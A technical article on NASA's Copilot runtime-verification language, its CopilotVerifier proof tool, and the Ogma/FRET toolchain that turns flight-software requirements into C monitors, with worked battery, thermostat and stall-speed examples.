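# Alwyn Goodloe on Copilot 3, Ogma and NASA's open-source monitoring toolchain

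## Why flight software is monitored, and why Copilot was redesigned

Copilot is an open-source programming language for writing monitors, small programs that run beside a piece of flight software, check it against stated safety properties and raise an alarm when a property fails. The user writes a short specification, and Copilot turns it into C code that fits the small computers aboard drones and aircraft. Work on the language began in 2008 under a NASA contract, and Alwyn Goodloe, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, has been involved since the start. In 2020 he, Ivan Perez and Frank Dedden described its third version, Copilot 3. A companion tool, Ogma, generates Copilot monitors from written requirements.

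Runtime verification checks a system against stated properties while it runs. *Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot*, a 2024 tutorial by Perez, Goodloe and Dedden, compares it with two older ways of gaining confidence in software, formal verification and testing. Formal verification proves that a property holds in every possible execution, but most programs are too large for it and few engineers have the training. Testing demonstrates correct behaviour only on the cases someone chose to try. A monitor checks only the current execution. Formally, it takes a specification φ, which states the property in a logic, and a trace τ, which records the system's states so far, and decides whether τ satisfies φ. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, by Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), gives typical examples of what monitors check: engine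 heat, an aircraft's position within its authorised airspace, and the autopilot's changes between flight modes.

Part of the case for such a check is that testing and proof both fall short for critical software. *Copilot*, the final report on the NASA contract (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2011), starts from the safety margin for civil avionics, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. Butler and Finelli had shown almost twenty years earlier that testing alone cannot establish a rate that low. As of 2011, proofs of functional correctness had reached programs of about ten thousand lines, while critical systems had millions.

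Hardware also fails in ways that proofs about source code don't cover. On Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, in August 2005, one of the Boeing 777's accelerometers had already failed and the software was using a backup. When the backup failed too, the software went back to the first one, and the autopilot made violent changes to the aircraft's pitch and airspeed. The fault-tolerance software relied on the assumption that both would never be out of action at once, which is the kind of assumption a monitor can check in flight.

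Monitoring establishes less than a proof does, though. If a monitor raises no alarm, the listed properties have held on this flight, as far as the sampled data can show. That gives no information about the next flight or about properties nobody wrote down. An alarm may also come after the harm is done, unless the specification leaves a margin.

### Goodloe's argument

Goodloe's single-author 2016 paper, *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, argues that this limited check can support a safety case for unpredictable systems. Avionics certification relies on predictability, and DO-178C, the standard guidance for airborne software, has no provisions for a system that does not behave predictably at certification, such as a vehicle that learns from experience. In a pattern known as the Simplex Architecture, the unassured component flies the vehicle while a monitor checks a safety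 property. If the property fails, control passes to a more conservative component, which engineers can assure by conventional means and which steers the vehicle into a safe state. The learning component then needs no proof of its own, but the safety case depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback being trustworthy.

Perez, Dedden and Goodloe write in *Copilot 3* (2020) that increasingly autonomous systems use machine learning and similar methods "that are not amenable to formal verification". Scott and colleagues still hold in 2026 that traditional approaches cannot assure such systems.

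Whether the pattern shrinks the problem or merely moves it depends on how much simpler the monitor is than the thing it watches. Goodloe has a case where the gap is very wide. Some algorithms that replan an aircraft's route in flight are too unpredictable for anyone to guarantee that the new route keeps clear of other traffic. NASA colleagues had found a formula that tests the result:

s · v ≥ ε (√(s · s − D²) / D) det(s, v)  and  ε det(s, v) ≤ 0

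Here s is the relative position of two aircraft, v their relative velocity after the planned manoeuvre, D the required horizontal separation (typically 5 nautical miles), and ε either 1 or −1. Some algebra shows that if both inequalities hold, the aircraft are drawing apart, or their straight courses will pass at least D from each other, on the side set by ε. This check works even if the planner is opaque, and it takes a few lines of Copilot. Domain experts had already validated the formula by simulation and by proof in the theorem prover PVS.

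Most of the paper, however, lists what can go wrong. Few safety properties come with a formula like that one. "Do not hit a pedestrian" has none, and "maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path" is precise but may not be what the expert wanted. The monitor also needs access to the relevant data. For aircraft separation, that means the planned manoeuvre from another program, positions from on-board sensors, and broadcasts from the other aircraft. Closed hardware and proprietary formats can make such data inaccessible, and in Goodloe's experience this has sometimes stopped a project altogether. A monitor can also cause harm itself. It may take processor time that the flight software needs, and several monitors that fire at once may start conflicting responses.

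The argument is weakest on the fallback. Goodloe concedes that in many domains a safe steering algorithm may be as hard to build as the adaptive one it replaces, and offers no general remedy. Where this is true, Simplex provides little benefit. The argument is strongest where experts have validated the property, the data are available, the alarm comes early enough to act on, and a simple safe response exists.

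### From the 2008 contract to Copilot 2

Whether the monitor itself can be trusted has been a concern since the project began. Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2012) ask "Who watches the watchmen?" in *Experience Report*, because a last line of defence must not fail, let alone introduce faults of its own.

In September 2008 NASA gave the contract to Galois, a software company, and the National Institute of Aerospace, a research institute in Hampton, Virginia, where Goodloe was then a staff scientist. Goodloe and Lee Pike of Galois first surveyed the field. According to Perez and colleagues, the survey found that most existing frameworks did not accommodate avionics, did not meet the constraints of hard real-time systems (those that must finish within a fixed time on every run), or required extensive instrumentation. Instrumentation means inserting extra code throughout the monitored program.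 Changing certified software in this way requires a costly new evaluation and may alter the software's timing.

So the team set its own conditions for monitors, which must not change the target's behaviour or timing, must not make recertification onerous, and must stay within the vehicle's limits on size, weight and power. Copilot therefore samples the running program's variables at intervals, without changing the program's code, and can miss a change that comes and goes between two samples. The team also required monitors to run in constant time and constant memory. Each step must finish within a known time and use an amount of memory fixed before the flight, since an embedded processor may have only a few kilobytes.

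The language's design follows from those rules. The team built it inside Haskell, a functional programming language, and took its model of data from two earlier languages, Lustre and LOLA. Users can draw on all of Haskell to assemble a specification, but it expands into a small core language in which every program uses bounded memory.

Copilot originally relied on other tools to generate C. Early versions translated specifications into Atom, a Haskell-based language for real-time control that Tom Hawkins designed at Eaton Corporation, and Atom produced the C. The team later added SBV, Levent Erkök's Haskell package for bit-level reasoning about programs, which can also generate C. Copilot 2 supported both for a time, but by 2016 Goodloe was describing only SBV.

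### Why Copilot 2 had to go

The borrowed generators limited what data Copilot 2 could read, and users soon ran into that limit. Embedded C programs usually group related values in a struct, which is a record with named fields, or in an array, rather than keeping them in separate variables. Perez and colleagues give the example of a GPS position held in a struct that the avionics update every second. Copilot 2 could not read the struct, so the user had to write C code by hand to unpack it into separate variables and make each one available to the monitor. Such cases were common enough to discourage users.

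Perez and colleagues say that arrays were excluded too, which is slightly too sweeping. Pike and colleagues in 2012 describe sampling single elements of a C array by index, and leave structs to future work. But Copilot did lack streams whose values were whole arrays. The 2011 report by Pike and colleagues has a good example of the problem this caused. To monitor MAVLink, a message protocol for small air vehicles, they passed each packet, up to 263 bytes long, through the monitor one byte at a time, which they called inefficient.

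Neither Atom nor SBV could generate code with structs and arrays, so Dedden (2018) designed a new C generator in *Compiling an Haskell EDSL to C*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University with Goodloe among the advisers. The new generator forced a considerable rewrite of the rest of Copilot. Dedden (2019), in *[Announcement] Copilot 3.0, a hard realtime C generator and runtime verification framework*, released the rewritten Copilot that April, naming himself and Goodloe as maintainers and Perez as a third developer. Perez, then at the National Institute of Aerospace, was first author of the 2020 report and became co-maintainer that December, according to the Copilot (2024) changelog. He now works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center. Dedden was at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Center when the report came out and at System F Computing by 2024.

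With the new generator, structs and arrays became ordinary values that a stream can carry, just as it carries numbers. The C code also became easier to read, which helps anyone tracing a line back to the specification. But Dedden, Goodloe and Perez (2019), in *Copilot 3.0*, admitted that error messages had become harder for users to understand, partly because the types now carried more information, and that structs sometimes required extra boilerplate.

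Copilot 2 could pass a specification to automatic theorem provers. Goodloe had used this feature to prove, among other things, that the separation formula gives the same verdict when s and v both change sign. Changing both signs describes the situation as seen from the other aircraft, so two aircraft that run the same check with the same ε will agree. Perez and colleagues called the feature useful but removed it in the redesign because it depended on several unmaintained Haskell packages and the team lacked the resources to maintain them. The feature has since returned. The Copilot (2025) changelog for the theorem-proving library records steady work on it, and Scott and colleagues list it among Copilot's current abilities.

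### The language, by way of a battery

Everything in Copilot is a stream, an endless sequence with one value per time step. The stream `constant True` has the value True at every step. Arithmetic works step by step, so adding two streams adds their first values, then their second values, and so on. A stream may also refer to itself, provided that it starts from a given value:

```haskell
counter :: Stream Int32
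counter = [1] ++ (counter + 1)
```

This yields 1, 2, 3 and so on. The operator `++` delays a stream by putting a fixed list in front of it, and `drop` looks ahead by skipping values. Perez and colleagues define both exactly. If s(t) is the value of stream s at step t, counting from 0, and the list xs has n elements, then (xs ++ s)(t) is the element of xs at position t when t < n, and s(t − n) afterwards. Similarly, (drop k s)(t) is s(t + k).

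Looking ahead in a stream is unsafe when a sensor has not yet produced the values. The typing rules in the Copilot 3 report therefore give every stream an amount of lookahead, which is infinite for a constant and zero for an external stream, which reads a C variable. Prepending n values to a stream adds n to its lookahead. Dropping k values subtracts k, and is allowed only if the lookahead is at least k. A combination of two streams has the smaller of their lookaheads. In practice, dropping a value from a bare external stream causes the compile-time error "Drop applied to non-append operation!", and dropping more values than the prepended list supplies causes "Drop index overflow!". Copilot reports both errors before it generates any C code.

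The report's running example monitors the battery of a drone:

```haskell
data Battery = Battery
  { temperature :: Field "temp" Int16
  , voltages    :: Field "volts" (Array 10 Word16)
  }

batt :: Stream Battery
batt = extern "battery" Nothing

volt0Plus1 :: Stream Word16
volt0Plus1 = (batt # voltages .!! 0) + 1

monitor = do
  trigger "large"     (volt0Plus1 > 8)  [arg counter]
  trigger "too_large" (volt0Plus1 > 10) []
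```

The first block mirrors a C struct with two fields, a 16-bit temperature and an array of ten cell voltages. A full specification also needs a short declaration that gives the struct's name in C. The `extern` line makes a stream from the global C variable `battery`, and the user can replace `Nothing` with made-up values for simulation. Copilot cannot check that the variable exists, but the C compiler and linker will report an error if it does not. The operator `#` selects a field, and `.!!` selects an array element, counting from zero. Newer code uses `!` instead of `.!!`, since Copilot 4.0 introduced `!` for the same purpose and version 4.3 removed `.!!`.

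The type `Array 10 Word16` includes the array's length, 10, so the generated C never has to request memory during flight, and the compiler can warn about a constant index, such as 11, that lies outside the array. If the index comes from an external variable, the compiler cannot determine its value, and checking it is up to the user.

A trigger pairs a Boolean stream with a C function, the handler, which the user writes. The condition describes the violation, so the handler runs when the stream is true. Suppose the first cell reads 7, 8, 9 and 10 on four successive steps:

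| Step | First cell | `volt0Plus1` | `large` | `too_large` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | no call | no call |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | call with argument 2 | no call |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | call with argument 3 | no call |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | call with argument 4 | call |

In 2020, Copilot specifications could read structs and arrays but could not produce modified copies of them. Version 3.20 added updates of struct fields in July 2024, and version 4.0 added updates of array elements that September, according to the language package's changelog (Copilot, 2025).

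### Statements about time

Many safety properties concern the order or duration of events. Copilot can express these with operators from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things are true. Libraries built on the core language provide these operators, each of which takes Boolean streams and returns another.

Past-time operators look back. `alwaysBeen x` is true if x has held at every step so far, `previous x` if it held one step ago, and `eventuallyPrev x` if it has ever held. The battery specification uses the last of these:

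```haskell
voltageWasTooHigh = eventuallyPrev ((batt # voltages .!! 0) >= 10)
```

This stream becomes true at the first reading of 10 or more, and stays true for good.

Operators that look forward raise a difficulty, because a monitor can see "always" fail but can never see it finally succeed. Perez and colleagues chose bounded operators, which look a stated number of steps ahead. Their example requires a safety system to engage within five steps of a violation, where `==>` means "implies":

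```haskell
safetyResponseTimely = voltageWasTooHigh ==> eventually 5 safetyEngaged
```

This formula states what should happen, so the trigger uses its negation. Because `safetyEngaged` is external and has no lookahead, the user must put extra samples in front of it. The monitor's result is then unavoidably some steps late. The report mentions this change only for `safetyEngaged`, but by its definition of `++`, `voltageWasTooHigh` needs the same delay. Otherwise, the formula compares the current voltage with the safety system's state several steps earlier.

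Metric operators take a range of time and a clock. The report's example is an alarm for a voltage that stays too high for too long:

```haskell
alwaysBeen 1 5 counter 1 voltageWasTooHigh
```

The first two numbers set the range, from one to five samples ago. `counter` is the clock, and the last number is the smallest gap between two samples. This example is also flawed, because `voltageWasTooHigh` never returns to false. A brief spike will set off the alarm a few steps later, even if the voltage has long been normal. Passing the plain comparison, `(batt # voltages .!! 0) >= 10`, instead gives the alarm the report describes.

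Copilot would translate either mistake faithfully into C, and no check on the generated code would find it. A theorem prover could find it if the user stated a suitable property, for instance that the alarm is off whenever the previous reading was below 10, which is true of the corrected formula but false of the published one. Since version 4.3, released in March 2025, Copilot's theorem-proving library can also produce a counterexample when such a property fails.

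## How a specification becomes C code, and how that code is verified

The aircraft runs the C code, not the specification, so confidence in a monitor depends on the translation between them. For years, the evidence that this translation was correct came from tests and partial comparisons. Then Galois, with Perez and Goodloe, built CopilotVerifier, which attempts a separate proof for each specification. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023) first described the tool, and the extended paper (Scott and colleagues, 2026) adds case studies. Both papers use a thermostat as their example.

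### From streams to a ring buffer

Slightly shortened and with two streams renamed, the thermostat's specification is:

```haskell
temp :: Stream Word8
temp = extern "temperature" Nothing

celsius :: Stream Float
celsius = (unsafeCast temp * constant (150.0/255.0)) - constant 50.0

average :: Stream Float
average = sum 5 (replicate 5 19.5 ++ celsius) / 5

spec = do
  trigger "heaton"  (average < 18.0) [arg average]
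  trigger "heatoff" (average > 21.0) [arg average]
```

The temperature probe supplies one byte, from 0 to 255, and `celsius` converts it to a temperature between −50 and 100 °C. `average` smooths out noise by taking the mean of five consecutive values. It uses five copies of 19.5 in place of readings the probe has not yet delivered.

A Haskell compiler turns this text into a program, and running that program writes a C file and a header file. On the way, Copilot reduces the specification to Copilot Core, a smaller language in which it has expanded all the helper definitions. Only one stream is left that needs memory. Copilot names it `s0`, and if p(n) is the byte that the probe supplies at step n, counting from 0, the stream's values are:

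s0(n) = 19.5 for n < 5, and s0(n) = 0.5882353 · p(n − 5) − 50 for n ≥ 5

The average becomes `s0` plus `drop 1 s0` and so on up to `drop 4 s0`, divided by 5, and both triggers contain that expression in full. Haskell has already replaced 150/255 with 0.5882353.Because Copilot programs use bounded memory, such a stream needs only a fixed number of stored values, which the C code keeps in a ring buffer. This is an array with an index that marks the oldest value. A new value overwrites the oldest one, and the index moves on, returning to zero after the last position. Scott and colleagues give a tidied version of the generated code. With some names changed, its core is:

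```c
static size_t idx = 0;
static float buf[5] = {19.5f, 19.5f, 19.5f, 19.5f, 19.5f};

void step(void) {
  if (average() < 18.0f) heaton(average());
  if (average() > 21.0f) heatoff(average());
  buf[idx] = (temperature * 0.5882353f) - 50.0f;
  idx = (idx + 1) % 5;
}
```

Here `average` is a C function that adds up the buffer and divides by 5. Copilot generates functions like this for streams, and they recompute the current value at each call instead of storing it. The file has no `main` function, so the surrounding application must call `step` once per time step and supply the two handlers.

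According to Perez and colleagues, the step function copies all external variables, then checks the triggers and calls their handlers, writes new values into the buffers, and finally advances the indices. The copying, which the tidied listing leaves out, protects against interruptions. If another task interrupts `step` and changes an input, code that reads the input directly could get two different values within one time step. In the battery monitor described earlier, `large` fires when the first cell reads 8 or more and `too_large` when it reads 10 or more. If the reading jumped from 7 to 10 between the two checks, the monitor would call `too_large` without `large`, which the specification rules out.

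The order of the other stages matters too. Hackage's *Changelog for copilot-c99-4.6* (2025) records a March 2020 fix for a bug that updated stream buffers too soon.

Suppose the probe's first two readings are 150 and 95, which `celsius` converts to 38.2 and 5.9 °C:

| Call of `step` | Buffer when the triggers run | Average | `heatoff` | Value then stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 19.5 | no call | 38.2 |
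| 2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 23.2 | call with 23.2 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 20.5 | no call | third reading |

The hot reading arrives at the first call but affects the triggers only at the second. This delay comes from the specification, which puts five values ahead of the first reading, and the C code reproduces it correctly.

### Earlier checks on the translation

For Copilot 2, Pike and colleagues had little money for assurance and relied on existing tools, including QuickCheck, a Haskell library for random testing. Their test program generated random specifications, translated each to C through Atom, ran the result and compared its output with that of Copilot's interpreter, which executes a specification directly. It tested about 1,000 specifications a minute, and bugs tended to show up within the first tens or hundreds.

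The SBV generator had no such tests. Instead, the team used CBMC, a model checker for C, to prove that the code from SBV and Atom computed the same values for all inputs over a chosen number of steps. Most of the bugs this caught were ordering errors, such as sampling inputs after computing the next values. But the comparison could not detect a mistake that had the same effect in both generators, unless it was a memory error, and it did not cover later steps.

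Copilot 3 had only one C generator, so its output could no longer be compared with that of another. Random testing against the interpreter returned, and appears in the changelog for December 2020. Goodloe's 2016 paper describes another approach, in which Copilot writes logical contracts into the comments of the C code and Frama-C, a static analyser, proves that the code satisfies them. Scott and colleagues note that the contracts sometimes needed editing by hand.

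### What CopilotVerifier proves

CopilotVerifier uses translation validation, which checks the result of each compilation rather than proving the compiler correct. It aims to prove that the specification and the C program are extensionally equal. This means that, for any sequence of inputs, both must call the same handlers with the same arguments at every time step, and one may crash only if the other does.

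Nobody can test every infinite sequence of inputs, so the proof uses a bisimulation. It treats each program as a system that moves from state to state, with each move labeled by the triggers that fire. A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two such systems. Whenever two states are related and either system makes a move, the other must be able to make a move with the same label so that the new states are also related. If the systems start in related states, an observer who sees only the labels can never tell them apart.

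For a Copilot stream s whose ring buffer `buf` has length k and current index idx, Galois' *copilot-verifier* (2025) defines the relation at time step n as:

0 ≤ idx < k  and  s(n + i) = buf[(idx + i) mod k]  for i = 0, …, k − 1

In other words, the buffer, read from its index onwards, contains the next k values of the stream.

To check this relation, the tool first translates both programs into logical formulas. Clang, a C compiler, translates the generated C into LLVM bitcode, a simpler intermediate language. Crucible, a library from Galois, then executes the bitcode symbolically, with symbols instead of numbers in the variables, so one run covers all possible values and produces a formula for each result. Copilot's theorem-proving library generates the corresponding formulas for the specification.

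Crucible also generates safety conditions. For `x + 42` on signed 32-bit integers, the condition is that the sum does not overflow, because the C standard leaves the effect of signed overflow undefined. So x must be less than 2³¹ − 42. (Scott and colleagues print 2³¹ − 32, apparently a slip.)

An SMT solver automatically decides whether such formulas can be satisfied. The solver, Z3 by default, then has to establish three things.

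1. The initial states match. For the thermostat, this means that each of the five places in the buffer contains 19.5, as the stream does, which makes five proof goals.
2. Every step preserves the match. Suppose that at some arbitrary time the buffer contains a, b, c, d and e, starting from the oldest, and that the stream has the same values. If the probe reads t, the stream's next five values are b, c, d, e and 0.5882353t − 50. The solver must show that the C buffer contains these values after `step`, read from the new index. Ten goals check such equalities, and thirty more check that every array access stays within bounds.
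3. The same triggers fire with the same arguments. The real handlers belong to the user's application, so the tool substitutes stubs that record their arguments and the condition under which the C code calls them. Two goals compare the conditions and two compare the arguments.

That makes 44 goals for the step. The proof starts from an arbitrary time and arbitrary matching values, so it also covers every later step, which the CBMC comparison could not do. The solver proves only these separate goals. The principle that together they amount to a bisimulation is outside the logic that SMT solvers handle, so it rests on the argument in the paper.

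Operations such as division and signed addition have no defined result for some inputs. By default, the proof fails if the C code could apply an operation to such an input. A second mode checks for "crash-equivalence" instead, which allows an undefined operation if the specification also has one on the same inputs. Galois warns that this comparison can be imprecise because clang sometimes widens 16-bit integers to 32 bits before adding them, so an overflow in the specification has no counterpart in the bitcode.

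### What it found and what it cost

While developing the verifier, the team ran it on examples from Copilot's test suite and found eight bugs in Copilot. One was in `signum`, which gives the sign of a number. It should return 0 for an input of 0, but the generated C returned 1. Others were memory errors. Some generated code read outside a stream's buffer, and streams of arrays produced C with undefined behaviour. According to Hackage, the buffer fix dates from August 2021, the `signum` fix from May 2022 and the array fix from January 2023. Scott and colleagues think random testing would probably have missed some of the memory errors. This is plausible, since a program can read outside an array and still print the right answer in a test.

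The eight bugs are good evidence that the proofs were worthwhile, since the existing tests had missed ordinary code-generation errors in the project's own examples. The effort was modest. The team completed the project in just under a year, and the verifier now has 1,854 lines of code, plus 871 that the team added to the theorem-proving library. The verifier was first released in February 2024, according to Hackage's *Changelog for copilot-verifier-4.6* (2025), and joined Copilot's main repository in July 2025.

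Raw solver queries are of little use to a certification auditor, so the verifier can print every goal with a plain description. Scott and colleagues also sketch a diagram that links these goals to the claim that the C code is correct. They have yet to work out with auditors what format would be convincing.

Their larger test case is an algorithm that tells a drone whether it is "well clear" of another aircraft. Let s be the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to the other and v their relative horizontal velocity. The time to their closest approach, and their distance at that moment, are:

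t = −(s · v) / (v · v)  and  d = |s + t v|

If v is almost zero, the specification sets t to 0 to avoid the division. A horizontal violation occurs if the aircraft are already within a threshold distance, or if d is within that distance and t lies between zero and a threshold time. The vertical test is similar but uses the difference in altitude and the time until the altitudes are equal. The trigger fires when there is both a horizontal and a vertical violation.

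All ten inputs to this monitor are external C variables, and it needs no past values, so it has no ring buffers to compare. The one large goal left is to prove that the specification and the C code call the handler under the same condition, which the solver does in less than a second. But the result is narrower than it may sound because of how the verifier treats floating-point numbers.

### Where the proof stops

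By default, the verifier treats every floating-point operation as an uninterpreted function. The solver assumes only that the same operation on the same inputs gives the same result, and has no rules for what addition or a square root does. Scott and colleagues chose this because SMT solvers support floating-point arithmetic poorly and functions such as sine hardly at all, while many Copilot monitors depend on them. The well-clear proof therefore shows that the C code applies the same operations in the same order as the specification, but not whether rounding errors could change the verdict near a threshold.

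This treatment is safe but can reject correct code. If the thermostat specification had divided one constant stream by another, as in `constant 150.0 / constant 255.0`, Copilot would have kept the division, but clang would have computed it at compile time, and the solver could not have matched the two. Since March 2025 users can choose standard floating-point semantics instead, but in that mode the verifier aborts on functions such as sine.

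Other correct programs fail verification because the proof of a step starts from arbitrary values. Scott and colleagues give the example of a two-element array whose index comes from a stream that alternates between 1 and 0. The index is always valid, but the verifier can't establish this because it replaces the stored values with symbols. The user has to state the fact as a property, which the verifier then assumes. A false assumption would undermine the proof, so each one needs its own justification. Sometimes the solver doesn't finish, and the user can only change its settings or rewrite the specification. The verifier also rejects specifications in which several triggers share a name, which Copilot itself has allowed since January 2025.

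More serious for a safety case are the parts that could be wrong without causing a proof to fail:

- **Clang.** The proof applies to the bitcode that clang produces with optimisation turned off (the setting `-O0`). At higher settings clang may replace a one-element array with a plain variable, and the verifier can then no longer find the buffer it expects. Users may still optimise the code that flies, or use another compiler, but they have to trust that this does not change its behaviour.
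- **Crucible.** Its model of LLVM could contain errors. Galois has tested it on a large set of problems from a software verification competition.
- **The meaning of Copilot.** The theorem-proving library contains its own account of what each stream operation means. Scott and colleagues have no robust way to test this beyond careful engineering and comparison by hand with the interpreter.
- **The handlers.** The proof assumes that they do not crash or alter the monitor's memory. A handler that writes into a ring buffer makes the proof irrelevant from the next step on.

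The paper's list omits the SMT solver, but a wrong answer from the solver would also undermine a proof. Of these weak points, the account of Copilot's meaning seems the hardest to dismiss, because if that account and the C generator both get an operation wrong in the same way, every proof goal will still succeed.

### The alternative: a verified compiler

A fully verified compiler would remove several of these gaps, and one exists, called Vélus, for Lustre, an older stream language on which Copilot partly draws. Vélus translates Lustre in several phases, and *The CoCompiler* (2025) explains that each phase comes with a proof in the theorem prover Rocq (formerly Coq) that it preserves the program's meaning. Vélus then passes its output to CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. *A formally verified compiler for Lustre* (Bourke, Brun and colleagues, 2017) proves that the resulting assembly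 code, run repeatedly, implements the meaning of the source program.

Scott and colleagues concede that manual proof of this kind can be more complete, and that existing Rocq work on floating-point arithmetic could overcome their difficulties with it. They decided against manual proof because of the effort. Vélus has an object-oriented intermediate language to support Lustre features that Copilot lacks, so adapting it would not be simple. Writing a new verified compiler would take considerable resources, and NASA already had a compiler in use that it needed to assure on a limited budget.

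Proving each program separately is a fairly small burden for a Copilot user, since the verifier can run again whenever the specification changes. The greater disadvantage is that CopilotVerifier's proof stops at the unoptimised bitcode compiled from the C, while the proof for Vélus continues to assembly. CompCert could narrow that gap for Copilot too. Copilot's developers experimented with it, but at the time it did not support many of their users' processors. It has since added RISC-V and AArch64, two common processor families, and Scott and colleagues plan to try it again.

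## How Ogma turns requirements into cFS and ROS 2 monitors

In 2020 the Copilot team still hand-coded the program that supplies a monitor's inputs and calls its step function. They were monitoring ICAROUS, NASA software that steers unmanned aircraft clear of obstacles and other traffic without constant human supervision. ICAROUS runs on the Core Flight System (cFS), a NASA framework in which flight applications exchange messages over a software bus.

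One of the monitors checked that ICAROUS engaged only after a traffic conflict. The Copilot 3 report by Perez and colleagues gives the condition for a violation:

```haskell
icarousEngaged &&
  alwaysBeen 3 5 clock 1 (bands # bNumConflictTraffic == 0)
```

This is true if ICAROUS is engaged and there was no conflict three to five samples earlier. To run the check, somebody had to write a cFS application that subscribed to the right messages, copied their contents into C variables, called the step function and logged any violation. A mistake in that code, such as copying the wrong field, gives a correct monitor the wrong data. Goodloe, Scott and Perez warn in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* (2024) that such errors may cause a whole mission to fail.

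Ogma generates this connecting code. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that produced cFS applications for ICAROUS. The first release followed in November 2021, according to *ogma-core* (Perez and Goodloe, 2026), the package that contains Ogma's commands. Ogma also generates the Copilot specification from requirements in FRET, NASA's requirements tool.

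### A stall requirement, from English to C

*Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) follows one requirement through every stage. It concerns stalling, a sudden loss of lift that can leave an aircraft out of control. In English, the requirement is that if the airspeed in flight is below 100 m/s, the autopilot must bring it back to at least 100 m/s within 10 seconds.

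An engineer first rewrites this in FRETish, the structured English that FRET can process. A FRETish requirement has up to six fields:

| Field | Stall requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (optional) | in flight mode | when the requirement applies |
| Condition (optional) | if airspeed < 100 | what starts the time limit |
| Component | the aircraft | what has to comply |
| Shall | shall | marks the obligation |
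| Timing (optional) | within 10 seconds | when the response is due |
| Response | satisfy (airspeed >= 100) | what must become true |

The rewritten requirement now places the obligation on the aircraft, so the verdict is the same whether the autopilot or a human pilot restores the speed. It also omits the unit. If the application supplied airspeed in knots, the threshold would effectively be about 51 m/s, and the mistake would not be visible in the formula or the C code.

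The choice of timing word matters too. NASA's 2024 slides on FRET list nine, including "always", "until" and "immediately". To help engineers choose, FRET describes each requirement in words and with a diagram, and it has a simulator. For the stall requirement, the diagram shows that the response must hold at least once within the ten seconds, so a single reading of 100 m/s counts as recovery, even if the next reading is 95 and starts a new time limit. An aircraft could therefore spend most of a flight just below 100 m/s without violating the requirement.

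FRET then translates the requirement into past-time temporal logic. The core of the resulting formula is:

*If the airspeed dropped below 100 exactly ten steps ago, it has been at least 100 at some step since.*

Starting a flight below 100 also counts as a drop. The rest of the formula requires the core to have held at every step since the flight began and at every step of earlier flights. The full formula repeats the core four times, and Perez and colleagues reasonably call writing such formulas by hand error-prone. Systematic tests support the correctness of FRET's own translation, and in 2020 they covered finite traces up to a certain length. Dutle and colleagues reported working on a proof, in the theorem prover PVS, that would cover all traces.

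Next, the engineer fills in a table of variables. `airspeed` and `altitude` are inputs, which the application must supply. `flight` is an internal variable, which the engineer defines as `altitude > 0.0`. If the altitude is measured from sea level, this definition counts an aircraft parked at an inland airfield as flying, and since its airspeed is zero, the monitor will raise an alarm after ten steps.

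FRET exports the formulas and the variable table together, and the command `ogma fret-component-spec` converts them, piece by piece, into Copilot. With the long formula cut, the result contains:

```haskell
airspeed :: Stream Double
airspeed = extern "airspeed" Nothing

propAvoidStall :: Stream Bool
propAvoidStall = PTLTL.alwaysBeen (...)

spec = trigger "handlerpropAvoidStall" (not propAvoidStall) []
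```

Ogma negates the property in the trigger. Copilot then generates the C code, and the paper gives these declarations from its header file:

```c
extern bool flight;
extern float airspeed;
void handlerpropAvoidStall(void);
void step(void);
```

They do not quite fit the earlier stages. A `Double` in Copilot should become a `double` in C, and if `flight` is computed from the altitude, the header should declare `altitude` instead. The generated specification in *Runtime Verification with Ogma* (Perez, 2023) does read `flight` from outside, so the two publications probably mix two versions of the example. The difference matters to the programmer, who in one version supplies an altitude and in the other has to decide when the aircraft is flying.

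The programmer also writes the handler, which may log the violation or take corrective action. Suppose that the aircraft has been flying above 100 m/s, and that the application calls `step` once a second:

| Second | Airspeed (m/s) | Drop exactly ten steps ago? | At least 100 in the last ten samples? | Handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | no | yes | no call |
| 1 | 98 | no | yes | no call |
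| 2–9 | 90 to 97 | no | yes | no call |
| 10 | 96 | no | no | no call |
| 11 | 99 | yes | no | call |
| 12 | 103 | no | yes | call |

The core of the formula fails only at second 11, and a reading of 100 at that moment would still have been in time. Perez words the same requirement as "in less than 10 seconds", which would make that recovery too late.

The handler is called at second 12, even though the aircraft has recovered, because the formula requires the core to have held ever since the flight began. After one failure, the property stays false and the handler runs at every remaining step of the flight. This is only a nuisance if the handler writes to a log. If it passes control to a backup system, the repeated calls don't show when the danger is over or whether a second failure has occurred.

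### From seconds to steps

The 10 in FRET's formula has no unit. In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) explain a related FRETish condition, `persisted(n, p)`, which becomes true when p has held for the previous n steps and still holds. They equate this with a duration of n time units. One step is therefore one unit of time, so "10 seconds" means ten seconds only if the application calls `step` once a second.

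If calls to `step` are Δ seconds apart, a limit of 10 in the formula means 10Δ seconds. At ten calls a second, the stall monitor would raise an alarm after one second, including for many aircraft that would recover in time. At one call every two seconds, it would raise the alarm after 20 seconds. An application that calls `step` 50 times a second needs 500 in the formula for a 10-second limit. CopilotVerifier cannot detect a wrong rate because the specification and the C code count the same steps.

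Copilot's metric operators take a clock, so a specification could measure real time if the application supplied elapsed time as an input. A clock that only counts calls, like `counter` in the battery example, has the same weakness as the bare 10.

The problem is worse when incoming messages drive the monitor. The ROS 2 node that Perez and colleagues describe re-runs all its monitors whenever any input arrives. If it receives airspeed and altitude in separate messages, each once a second, it calls `step` twice a second and the limit shrinks to five seconds. Adding an unrelated requirement that reads a motor current 50 times a second raises the rate to 52 calls a second and cuts the limit to about a fifth of a second, even though the stall requirement is unchanged. If every input fails during a stall, the count stops and the monitor reports nothing.

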